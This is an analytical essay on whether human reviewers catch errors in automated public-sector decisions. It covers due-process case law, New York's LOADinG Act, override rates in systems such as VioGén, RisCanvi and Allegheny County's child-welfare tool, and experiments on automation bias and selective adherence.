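In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities successfully challenged the formula Idaho used to set their yearly care budgets. They sued after their budgets fell, partly because the state's notices didn't adequately explain the cuts. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld an order protecting them, and in 2016 a district judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process. The case depended on the quality of the formula and on whether people could challenge its results, and requiring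 an employee to sign off on each budget would not have fixed either problem.

But the litigation took years, and the people who brought it had lawyers and expert help. A single claimant whose payment was stopped would struggle to do the same. The 2016 ruling also came from a trial court, so other courts don't have to follow it.

### Why courts rarely ask what the official was thinking

American courts usually don't let a claimant ask the officer under oath whether they opened the payroll record. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Secretary of Agriculture had set the fees of livestock agents at the Kansas City stockyards, and a trial court let lawyers ask him how closely he had studied the record and how he had consulted his staff. The Supreme Court said that he should never have faced those questions, and compared him to a judge, who can't be cross-examined about the reasoning behind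 a judgment.

In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Court recognised an exception for strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour. An officer who trusts the software too much is usually not acting in bad faith. Time stamps showing hasty confirmations would help, but the claimant would first have to get them, and courts normally review only the record the agency had before it when it decided.

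In the Uber case, the Amsterdam court instead put the burden of proof on the company. The American rule sensibly protects officials, who could hardly do their jobs if every disappointed applicant could cross-examine them. But it fits poorly with the "principal basis" test, because Kupor tells agencies to ask what in fact justified a decision, and under *Morgan* the person affected usually cannot ask that in court.

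### New York's LOADinG Act

A state can require human review by statute, which a later governor cannot rescind alone. New York did so in December 2024 with the Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government (LOADinG) Act. As first passed, the act barred state agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver public assistance, or in ways that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without continuing "meaningful human review". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks and limits, be trained in its use and have the authority to change its decisions.

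That is a clearer standard than "suitable" oversight, and an officer whose manager forbids refusals would fail it. It is less useful for judging whether the officer has enough time or can see the payroll record. Amendments in early 2025 shifted the act's focus towards disclosing automated tools used in employment and keeping a state inventory of AI, so it is doubtful how far a benefits claimant can still rely on the original review requirement.

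## How often do officials overrule the system in practice?

Published override rates range from under 1% in Polish job centres to more than 80% in the units that check airline passengers' data for EU governments. Most count how often staff disagreed with the software, and only a few show whether staff were right.

### What an override rate can show

Suppose a system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 500 are wrong, and reviewers change 100. The override rate is 1%. If all 100 were errors, the reviewers caught 20% of the errors and 400 wrong results remain. If they chose the 100 at random, they corrected about 5 errors and made about 95 correct results wrong. The agency then has about 590 wrong results, more than the 500 it would have had without review.

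The override rate therefore sets only an upper limit on the error detection rate. Reviewers who make 100 changes can't have corrected more than 100 of the 500 errors. Anyone who also knows how often the system is wrong can prove that a review is poor when there are far fewer changes than errors. But nobody can prove from the override rate that a review is good. That requires finding out which outputs were wrong, independently of what the reviewers thought, and counting how many of those the reviewers changed.

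| System | What staff did | What the record measures |
|---|---|---|
| Polish tool for sorting unemployed people | Changed just under 1% of results | Agreement |
| VioGén, Spain (risk of repeated domestic violence) | Left about 95% of scores unchanged | Agreement |
| RisCanvi, Catalonia (risk that prisoners reoffend) | Agreed in 95% of cases or more, by an official's estimate | Agreement |
| Risk scores in US courts | Often detained people whom the tool recommended releasing | Agreement |
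| Allegheny County's child-welfare tool | Followed wrongly calculated scores less often than correct ones | Error detection |
| Live facial recognition, London police | Rejected 16 of 42 matches | Error detection, in part |
| EU passenger data | Rejected at least five of every six matches | Disagreement, with staff deciding what was an error |
| MiDAS, Michigan (unemployment fraud) | Took part in findings that were wrong 44% of the time | Errors left after review |

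### Poland: clerks who disliked the tool but followed it

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres had to assign every unemployed person one of three profiles, which determined what help the person could get. A clerk interviewed the person and recorded the answers, and software added up points from 24 questions. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* analyses the scoring rules, which the labour ministry had kept secret until a digital rights group won a court case. A total above 22 points put someone in the second profile, and a total above 59 put them in the third. Job centres offered people in the third profile very little, which may have affected between 300,000 and 400,000 people a year.

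Clerks could refuse the system's result, but early statistics indicated that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. That rate may not hold for all five years. Most clerks lacked the time to consider each decision, and they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change.

The low rate is not a sign of trust, since many clerks were evidently approving the results of a tool that their own offices thought little of. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work, and 80% thought the system should change.

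However, the override rate may understate how much clerks influenced the results. Clerks had to fit people's responses into predefined answers, such as one of 22 options for the main obstacle to finding work. AlgorithmWatch also found that some offices adjusted decisions to suit what the unemployed person wanted. A clerk who preferred a different profile could presumably get it by recording a different answer, which would not have counted as an override.

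This record can hardly measure how well clerks caught errors, because nobody can look up a person's true "employability". The points partly reflected officials' views of how unemployed people should behave. For example, someone who had registered mainly to get health insurance received 4 points, while someone who wanted training received none. The harm of a wrong profile is also hard to judge. The third profile brought little help with finding work, but it brought free health insurance without any duty to look for a job. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska point out in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that appeals could not reveal mistakes the clerks had missed, because profiling deprived people of the right to appeal.

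### VioGén: officers who may only raise the score

Police in Spain, outside Catalonia and the Basque Country, have used software called VioGén since 2007 to estimate how likely a man is to attack his partner or former partner again. An officer answers 35 questions about the case, and the software assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. Women at the lowest levels mostly get follow-up calls, while those at the highest may get police protection around the clock.

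Officers keep VioGén's score in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), which took the figure from a 2014 study. Spanish officials still gave about the same figure a decade later, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Star. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* repeated it in January 2025. The figure describes VioGén before the overhaul, so staff may behave differently now.

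Eticas found that officers could raise a score but not lower it, so the other 5% of cases must all be increases. The restriction makes sense if the worst mistake is to send a woman in danger home without protection. But it meant that officers could not correct a score that was too high, even where a single officer was looking after more than 100 victims, as one police union complained.

The 95% figure doesn't establish Eticas's conclusion that officers are relying on the system instead of their own judgement, though they may be. The officer who reviews the score also entered the answers that produced it, so the officer should often agree with it. Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of officers left the score unchanged, but the figure is a share of cases. A small group of officers could be making nearly all the changes.

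It is also hard to say which scores officers should have changed. According to the Interior Ministry, about 14% of the women whom VioGén rated as low risk later reported further harm, as did 8% of those it rated as negligible risk. To catch the low-risk cases, officers would have had to identify about 14 women in every 100 on the day they came to the police station. A low score followed by an attack isn't necessarily a mistake, because some women at low risk will still be attacked.

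Some scores rest on missing facts, however, and an officer can look for those. In January 2022 Lobna Hemid told police near Madrid that her husband had beaten her. VioGén rated her as low risk, the police accepted the score, and seven weeks later he killed her. Neighbours who had heard her screams during the beating told the Times that the police never interviewed them. An officer who had talked to them might have changed some of the answers used to calculate her score.

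The Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women who were killed after VioGén had assessed them, and found that 55 had risk scores of negligible or low. The ministry objected that some killings took place more than a year after the first assessment and that a different partner committed others. The sample also includes only women who were killed, so it leaves out women whom officers protected by raising a score.

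Other officials may also rely on the score, but the police override rate doesn't count their decisions. In 2016 a judge refused Stefany González Escarraman a restraining order, citing her negligible score and her husband's lack of a criminal record. Her husband killed her about a month later, and in 2020 her family won a case against the state. The police figures would count her case as one accepted score, although both the police and the judge had relied on it.

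### RisCanvi: how many errors could validators have caught?

Catalonia's prisons introduced RisCanvi in 2009 to estimate risks such as reoffending. Staff assess each prisoner on up to 43 factors, and the full version of the tool rates each risk as low, medium or high. About 100 employees, called validators, then decide whether the rating fits the information their colleagues entered. Judges see the result when they consider parole.

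The head of the rehabilitation service estimated in an interview with AlgorithmWatch that the validators' decision matches the algorithm's in "95% of cases, if not more" (AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*). *Algorithm used in Catalan prisons has 'substantial deficiencies,' audit finds* (Desmarais, 2024) reports that the head of Eticas, which has audited RisCanvi, said there was no measurement of how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions. The estimate may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

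Figures on RisCanvi's errors make it possible to work out an upper limit on how many the validators caught. An official report from 2014 found that the tool rated 77% of the prisoners who later reoffended as medium or high risk, a measure known as sensitivity. (AlgorithmWatch's article explains this figure the wrong way round.) The tool rated 57% of those who didn't reoffend as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong.

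These figures imply that about 110 of every 1,000 prisoners reoffended. The tool would have missed about 25 of them and given a medium or high rating to about 383 prisoners who didn't reoffend, for a total of 408 errors. If validators changed 50 of the 1,000 ratings, they corrected at most 12% of the errors. This calculation is rough because the official made the 95% estimate several years after the report, and the tool had changed by then. Many of the 408 errors were also forecasts that proved wrong only later, so no validator could have recognised them at the time.

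The result also depends on what counts as an error. The data firm Dribia audited RisCanvi for the Catalan government, and its *Informe Tiresias* (2024) counted only a high rating as a warning. By that measure, the full version of the tool missed 81% of the people who later reoffended and gave false warnings about 6% of those who didn't. Most of the tool's errors in the 2014 report were false warnings, whereas in Dribia's audit most were probably missed reoffenders. The two used different data, but much of the difference comes from the medium ratings, which the 2014 report counted as warnings and Dribia did not. An agency has to decide which ratings count as warnings before it can say what share of the errors its reviewers catch.

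RisCanvi was still in use in June 2026, when *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) described gaps in the records. Staff are supposed to assess each prisoner every six months, but most prisoners have waited longer between assessments. A study reported by the Catalan newspaper Ara in February 2025 found that about 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no valid risk assessment. An override rate leaves these prisoners out because there is no rating for validators to overrule.

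### American judges: frequent departures, mostly towards detention

Many American courts use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or commit another crime before trial. Judges are free to disagree with these scores. Green cites evidence from several jurisdictions that judges often override recommendations to release people, which increases detention. He also cites studies in which judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

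In Kentucky, the best-known case, a law that took effect in 2011 required judges to consider a risk score and made release without money bail the normal outcome for people with low or moderate scores. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 article that judges changed how they set bail at first but gradually returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found a year later that judges departed from the recommended outcome more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. This pattern would fit selective adherence, the tendency to follow an algorithm's advice more readily when it matches one's prior beliefs or stereotypes. However, court records can't show what the judges believed.

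These judges were not rubber-stamping, but it is hard to say how often they were right. If a judge detains someone the tool recommended releasing, nobody learns whether that person would have come back to court, while a release that goes wrong is visible and may make the newspapers. A judge who wants to avoid blame therefore has a reason to override recommendations to release, but not recommendations to detain.

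Judges may also depart from a score for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a sentencing tool in Virginia that recommended alternatives to prison for people with low scores. They found that judges departed from it partly to be lenient with young defendants, whom the tool rated as risky because of their age. Young people do reoffend more often, so the scores were reasonable forecasts. But a judge also has to decide how much punishment someone deserves, and many people think youth is a reason for mercy. Counting these departures as errors assumes that a sentence should depend only on the risk of reoffending.

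### Allegheny County: staff who noticed wrong scores

The strongest field evidence that reviewers can detect errors comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone there reports possible abuse or neglect, a call screener uses the risk score that Green discussed to help decide whether the county should investigate. For a time the software miscalculated some of the model's inputs, so staff saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the staff's decisions.

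A 2020 study reported that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. This is much better evidence than an override rate, because the researchers knew which scores were wrong without relying on the staff's opinion. The staff also weren't taking part in an experiment and didn't know about the fault in the system. They could, however, notice when a score didn't fit the other information they had, including what the caller had said and the county's records on the family.

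In the study, a score was "wrong" only if it differed from what the model should have produced. Staff who can spot such a score can't necessarily tell when the model has worked as intended but still made a bad forecast about a particular child.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues reported in 2022 that the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated in the same county was 9%, and would have been 20% if staff had simply followed the algorithm. The 20% figure describes a policy the county never adopted, and a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that staff decisions were more accurate. Still, discretion seems to have narrowed a racial gap in Allegheny County and widened one in Kentucky. An agency would have to check its own cases rather than assume either effect.

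### When staff reject many matches

Reviewers have an easier task when software matches people to a list, because there is a right answer and they can often find it quickly. Even so, they can reject a high share of the matches and still let many errors through.

Green cites a study of London police who tested live facial recognition, which compares faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. The officers judged the system's matches correct about three times as often as they were. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, who observed the trials, counted 42 matches that officers assessed. The officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four of them in the crowd. They checked the identities of the remaining 22, and only eight had been matched correctly.

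Officers rejected 38% of the matches, which hardly suggests rubber-stamping, but they still acted on at least 14 wrong ones. If all 16 of the matches they rejected were wrong, they caught 16 of 30 known errors, or just over half. This record comes close to measuring how well officers detected errors, because the identity checks showed whether the accepted matches were right. Nobody checked the rejected matches, however, so some of those people may have been on the list.

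The EU requires this kind of review for air passengers. Under a 2016 directive, airlines send booking data to a unit in each country. The unit compares the data with police databases and with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must check every match individually before passing it on. Other authorities must not rely on the automated result alone when making a decision that seriously affects a passenger.

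In *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), decided in June 2022, the Court of Justice noted that staff who individually reviewed the software's matches in 2018 and 2019 found at least five out of every six to be wrong and cleared the people concerned.

This figure comes from a process that relies on staff to reject wrong matches. Booking data can contain misspelt names and often lack a date of birth, so a search broad enough to find the right people will also return many others. The high rate shows that staff in these units do more than approve what the software gives them. It doesn't show how many of the remaining 100 matches were also wrong. Nor does it show whether staff cleared some people they should have passed on, because the only evidence that a rejected match was wrong is the reviewer's decision to reject it.

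The court let the directive stand but interpreted it strictly and set out what the review must involve. The units need clear, objective criteria for checking a match, and they must keep records of the checks. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result. The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria without human intervention, partly because nobody might be able to tell why such a system had produced a match, which could make the individual review pointless. The French Conseil constitutionnel had adopted a similar rule for decisions made solely by algorithm, but the Court of Justice applied it to a system in which a person checks every result.

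### MiDAS: two explanations for the same error rate

Michigan's MiDAS system seems to offer a direct test of human involvement. Its fraud findings were wrong 93% of the time without staff involvement and 44% of the time with it. The 93% figure comes from a state review that overturned 20,965 of 22,427 findings.

Suppose staff had received the same mix of cases as the software. Of every 1,000 accusations, 930 would have been false and 70 true. If staff confirmed all 70 true ones, and 44% of the accusations they confirmed were false, they would have confirmed 55 false accusations and dismissed the other 875, or 94% of the false ones.

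Suppose instead that the agency sent staff the stronger cases, of which 44% were false from the start, and that staff approved every one. They would have caught no errors, and the published figure would be the same. The 44% counts only the errors that remained after review, so the quality of the review could lie anywhere between these two extremes. Narrowing the range would require knowing how many accusations the staff dismissed.

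### Reviewers who don't learn why

All of these records depend on what the reviewers could see. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority used a model to score applications and sent those with the highest risk scores to staff for review. According to *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 Amnesty International report, the staff received no information about why the model had given an application a high score. One of the factors that raised the score was not having Dutch nationality.

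A reviewer who doesn't know that a family was flagged partly because of its nationality can't object to that. The reviewer sees an application flagged as risky and looks for something wrong with it, such as a missing signature or a fee the parents hadn't fully paid. The authority interpreted the law so strictly that a small shortcoming could cost a family the whole year's benefit. Staff might therefore have confirmed a flag for what seemed a proper legal reason, even though the family's nationality had contributed to the flag. In an override rate, this would have counted as a case the software got right.

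Dutch public bodies now publish more about their algorithms. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines one city's entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare. The entry describes the data the tool uses, the laws it applies and the caseworkers' discretion over the final decision. Parents in the childcare benefits scandal had less information than this, but a description of caseworkers' discretion doesn't show how often they use it.

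Britain's Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases to recommend which cases staff should act on and how. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that officials must write an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. These explanations could be useful for showing what reviewers noticed that the software missed. But with thousands of cases waiting, some officials will probably accept doubtful recommendations to save time, so the acceptance rate will partly reflect the extra work of rejecting them.

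## What do experiments show about why reviewers defer?

Researchers can seldom tell from field records why an official agreed with the software, because they don't know what the official would have decided without it. Experimenters can find out by giving similar people the same cases with different advice, and by planting errors. Of the causes of deference their results suggest, the best supported are that people stop checking once software monitors a task for them, and that they accept advice more readily when it fits what they already think. The evidence for fear of blame and loss of skill is much weaker. Very few experiments have involved officials deciding real cases.

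### Students in a flight simulator

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka developed the idea of automation bias in the 1990s while studying aircraft cockpits. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simple simulator, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and map were always right.

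Each student faced 100 events. Students with the aid got no alert for six events that needed a response and a wrong instruction on six others. The table shows how many events the average student handled correctly. Some entries follow from Skitka's averages by subtraction.

| What the aid did | Events | Correct with the aid | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the right instruction | 88 | 83.0 | 71.9 |
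| Gave no alert | 6 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| Total | 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students without the automated aid made almost no mistakes on the 12 events where it failed, while students with it got more than half of them wrong. Nearly a quarter of those with the aid followed all six of its wrong instructions. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) argued that the gap should raise serious concern about cockpit design. But students with the aid made fewer mistakes overall, because it prevented more than it caused. A benefits agency could likewise make fewer errors overall but leave a new group of claimants with errors that nobody catches.

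Skitka tested whether the students had looked at the gauges and believed the aid anyway, or had not looked. Seventy other students read a scenario in which a computer reported a fire in one engine and the gauges showed that the other was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, as the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges varied. They mostly followed the more reliable source, and when the two were equally reliable they had no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably failed to check the gauges, rather than checking and dismissing them.

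The comparison is imperfect because students reading a scenario had no joystick to handle and knew the exact odds. Still, it suggests that an officer who sees the payroll record next to the flag is much better placed to judge the flag than one who has to open another program to find the record. Adding a second person may not help much, since pairs in another simulator study, with 144 students, made about as many of these errors as people working alone.

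### Do people trust software more than a human adviser?

The simulator experiment compared advice with no advice, so it can't show whether students would have trusted a human co-pilot just as much. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc examined this in three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants made a decision about teachers after being given a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had.

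In the first study, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. The second study, with 904 people, had the same result and also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This pattern, called selective adherence, also occurred with human advice.

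The third study tested 1,345 civil servants. They didn't favour the algorithm either, but they showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggested that the childcare benefits scandal, which had broken shortly before, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the study couldn't separate the scandal's effect from the effects of officials' training or a wish to give the acceptable answer. These experiments therefore provide evidence of selective adherence to stereotypes among Dutch citizens but not Dutch officials.

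These studies cast doubt on the idea that a computer's output has special authority, which worried the European Commission in 1992. They don't show that people resist algorithms, because the comparison would have found no difference even if participants had accepted four out of five predictions from both sources without thinking. An officer may defer to a fraud investigator's note as readily as to a score. The score may still do more harm, because a faulty model produces scores for every officer in the agency, while a careless investigator affects far fewer files.

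### Advice that fits what the reviewer already thinks

The clearest evidence that officials favour advice they already agree with comes from a study of Dutch police officers published in 2023. Friso Selten, Marcel Robeer and Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen gave officers recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing, some of which matched the officers' professional judgement. The officers trusted and followed the matching recommendations more than the others. The researchers noted that officers who trust their own judgement may reject bad advice, but may also reject good advice that would have corrected a prejudice.

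Experiments with risk scores have found racial and social differences that could have a similar cause. Ben Green and the computer scientist Yiling Chen (2019) asked 554 online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would get into trouble if released before trial. Those who saw a risk score predicted less accurately than the score alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the score's. Seeing the score also led them to rate Black defendants as riskier and white defendants as less risky.

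Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) found a similar pattern among 340 American judges, who sentenced a hypothetical defendant described as either relatively poor or relatively affluent. Adding a risk assessment raised the likelihood of a prison sentence for the poor defendant from about 46% to 61%, and lowered it for the affluent one from about 60% to 44%. Neither experiment measured what participants believed beforehand, so selective adherence is only one possible explanation.

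### Professionals who received discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether people correct a system that discriminates. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment from the summer of 2023 with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and played a game that measured whether they repaid trust. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen had done well.

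About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that left out gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants who got advice how the model treated gender and nationality, and warned those using the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

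Participants followed the fair and generic models equally. Professionals who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair model removed this preference but not bias over nationality, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and Italians. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary from the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

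These professionals did not rubber-stamp the model's advice. Even when the model graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, and Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow an algorithm even when it does better. The generic model's influence was weak, but it still changed the overall pattern of choices because it pushed every choice in the same direction. An agency whose staff often overrule its software could therefore still pass on the software's bias.

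Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that participants followed the generic model more often when it agreed with their own preferences, but their results support this only weakly. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as with no model, so the advice doesn't seem to have strengthened those preferences. Participants were also paid for picking strong performers, not for treating applicants equally, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' own checks. A caseworker with a legal duty not to discriminate would have a stronger reason to resist the generic model's advice.

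### A judge with and without a risk score

Seeing a risk score can also lead people to give risk more weight relative to other goals. In a 2021 experiment, Green and Chen had 2,140 members of the public act as officials deciding on either pretrial release or government loans for home improvements. In the pretrial cases, people who saw a risk score became more sensitive to differences in risk, which widened the racial gap in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, they became more cautious, which reduced the aid they gave by 8.3%. An override rate would miss this shift in priorities, since participants may have disagreed with the score's recommendation as often as before.

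A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment on real defendants. This score uses a person's age and record to estimate the risk that they will miss court or be arrested again. In a randomly selected group of the trial's roughly 1,900 cases, a judge received the assessment before deciding whether to require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return. In the other cases, the judge decided without it. Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2023) found that the assessment had little overall effect on the judge's decisions.

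Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) then asked whether the assessment had made those decisions more accurate. Nobody can observe how a person who had to post bail would have behaved without that condition. Random assignment partly solves this problem, as an invented example shows.

Suppose there are 1,000 people in each group. Without the assessment, the judge releases 700 people on a signature, and 560 of them cause no trouble. With it, the judge releases 720, and 570 cause no trouble. Mistaken releases have therefore risen from 140 to 150. Nobody knows how many people in each group would have behaved well if released, but the number should be about the same in both because assignment was random. If the judge released ten more of the people who would behave well, he or she must have demanded bail needlessly from ten fewer. The two changes cancel out, so overall accuracy is the same. The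 method assumes that the assessment affects defendants only through the judge's decision.

With the real data, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in accuracy when the judge saw the assessment's recommendation. They also calculated that replacing the judge with the recommendation, or with a large language model, would have made the decisions less accurate. This is the literature's strongest test of a public decision-maker, since the cases were real and the researchers controlled when the judge saw the advice. But the study covers only one court and a judge who was legally free to disagree. A benefits officer with a daily quota and a supervisor may well behave differently.

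### How well each cause is supported

Researchers have varied some of the proposed causes of deference directly, while others rest on interviews or on comparisons that have several explanations.

| Possible cause | Have experimenters varied it? | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Contrary information is missing or takes effort to find | Indirectly, in the flight studies | People weighed both sources sensibly once they had them side by side |
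| The advice fits a prior belief | Yes | More adherence among Dutch police and citizens, but no effect of stereotypes among civil servants |
| Errors are rare | Yes, mostly in search tasks | People miss more of them |
| Time pressure and complexity | Yes | Both may increase reliance |
| Fear of blame | Only in part | Making people answerable for accuracy helped students but not pilots |
| Loss of skill | No | A decline among doctors that may have other causes |

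*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), the study of Allegheny County's miscalculated scores, summarises earlier experiments in which people seemed to rely more on decision support when they were hurried or their tasks were complex. The Polish clerks' experience fits this. Time pressure also affects the other causes of deference, because an officer with two minutes can't look up information that takes five minutes to find.

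The experiments on rare errors concern attention more than trust. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search cluttered images for a tool, a task similar to screening luggage. Volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. No software was advising them, so trust in a machine can't explain the result. People who rarely find anything seem to give up the search sooner. A reviewer of a very accurate system also rarely finds an error, so improving the system could make the reviewer worse at spotting the errors that remain.

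The effect of blame depends on what people have to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found in 2000 that students made fewer automation errors if they had to account for their accuracy. The result was less clear for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots trained on modern electronic cockpits. Telling the pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

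These studies made people answer for mistakes in general. Officials often have a more specific fear, that they will be punished for wrongly overruling the software but not for wrongly agreeing with it. None of the experiments above tested that difference, so the evidence for it comes from interviews and field evidence such as the Polish clerks' accounts. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, 13 professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Interviews with 13 volunteers can suggest this mechanism but can't establish how common it is.

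In Skitka's experiment, students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. But they answered after the flight, so those who had noticed their mistakes may have been looking for an excuse.

Loss of skill is the explanation for deference with the least support. In a 2025 study of colonoscopies at four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in about 28% of patients before the centres introduced AI and 22% afterwards. But the centres had not assigned doctors to AI at random, and a change in patients may also have contributed to the drop. An agency could plausibly have the same problem if new officers learn by confirming automated flags and never assess a claim from the beginning. However, skill in finding growths on a screen may fade differently from knowledge of benefits law.

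Experience may not reduce deference. Researchers report in *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* (The Parliament Magazine) that participants in their experiment didn't learn to disregard poor recommendations over several rounds, even after an explanation of how the algorithm worked. Officials may find this even harder to learn, because many never hear whether a decision was right. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they lacked such feedback.

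### Recommendations from language models

Most of these experiments showed reviewers a score, a ranking or a short instruction. A large language model can also summarise a file and write reasons for a decision. Those reasons might make its mistakes easier to catch, because an officer can compare each one with the record, but they might also persuade an officer who would have questioned a number alone. Few experiments have tested either possibility with government staff.

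The closest evidence comes from medicine. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors written cases to diagnose, along with recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in some of the recommendations. These doctors scored more than ten percentage points lower on diagnosis than the others, even though all 44 had been trained to use AI. The doctors were assigned to the groups at random, so the planted errors caused the difference. But the trial was small and used written cases. It also had no group that received the same errors from a human colleague, so we can't tell whether the doctors trusted the model in particular or would have trusted any confident adviser.

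### What laboratory studies leave out

The students and online workers in these experiments have no legal training, no colleagues to consult and nothing to lose if a stranger's payment stops, so they may defer more than officials would. They also have no backlog or supervisor, which could make them defer less. Laboratory results could therefore overstate or understate how much officials defer, and simply discounting all of them would be a mistake.

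How much people defer to an AI system depends partly on their experience with AI. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI tended to reject its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. An hour's introduction to a new system could in principle make an agency's officers trust it more than they should.

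Hypothetical cases also leave out much of the information a real officer could get. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments, participants couldn't phone the school or ask for another report. Laboratory studies may therefore underestimate reviewers who have good independent information, as Allegheny County's call screeners did, and they provide little evidence about reviewers who could find such information but don't try.

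Experimenters also have to plant errors often enough to count them. If 2% of a system's outputs are wrong, a reviewer must check about 1,000 cases to see 20 errors, which is too many cases for a volunteer to check in an afternoon. The Joint Research Centre gave each professional 12 pairs, and Skitka's students faced 12 failures among 100 events. Wolfe's results suggest that people checking a system that fails much less often might catch an even smaller share of its errors.

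### Is deferring to a good system a mistake?

Critics of the research on automation bias object that following a system which is usually right is good judgement. Suppose software is right in 94% of cases, and an officer judging the same information is right in 80%. If their mistakes are unrelated, then out of 1,000 cases only the software is right in 188 and only the officer is right in 48, so the software is right in about four out of five disagreements. An officer who always defers to the software will make 60 mistakes, compared with 200 for one who always follows their own judgement.

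A review by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) supports this objection. It combined 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations, and was concentrated in tasks where people had to make decisions. Combining the two tended to improve on the person's performance when the person was better alone, but to fall short of the AI's when the AI was better alone. Agencies usually buy software because they believe it outperforms their staff, which is the situation where human involvement did worst.

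The calculation changes once the officer has information that the software lacked. If opening the payroll record and checking the date of birth makes the officer right 99% of the time, the officer will be right in about six out of seven disagreements and should overrule the software. Whether deference is rational therefore depends on both the system's accuracy and what the reviewer could find out. On accuracy alone, Skitka's students made a mistake when they followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions, because they knew that the gauges were always right and had them on the same screen.

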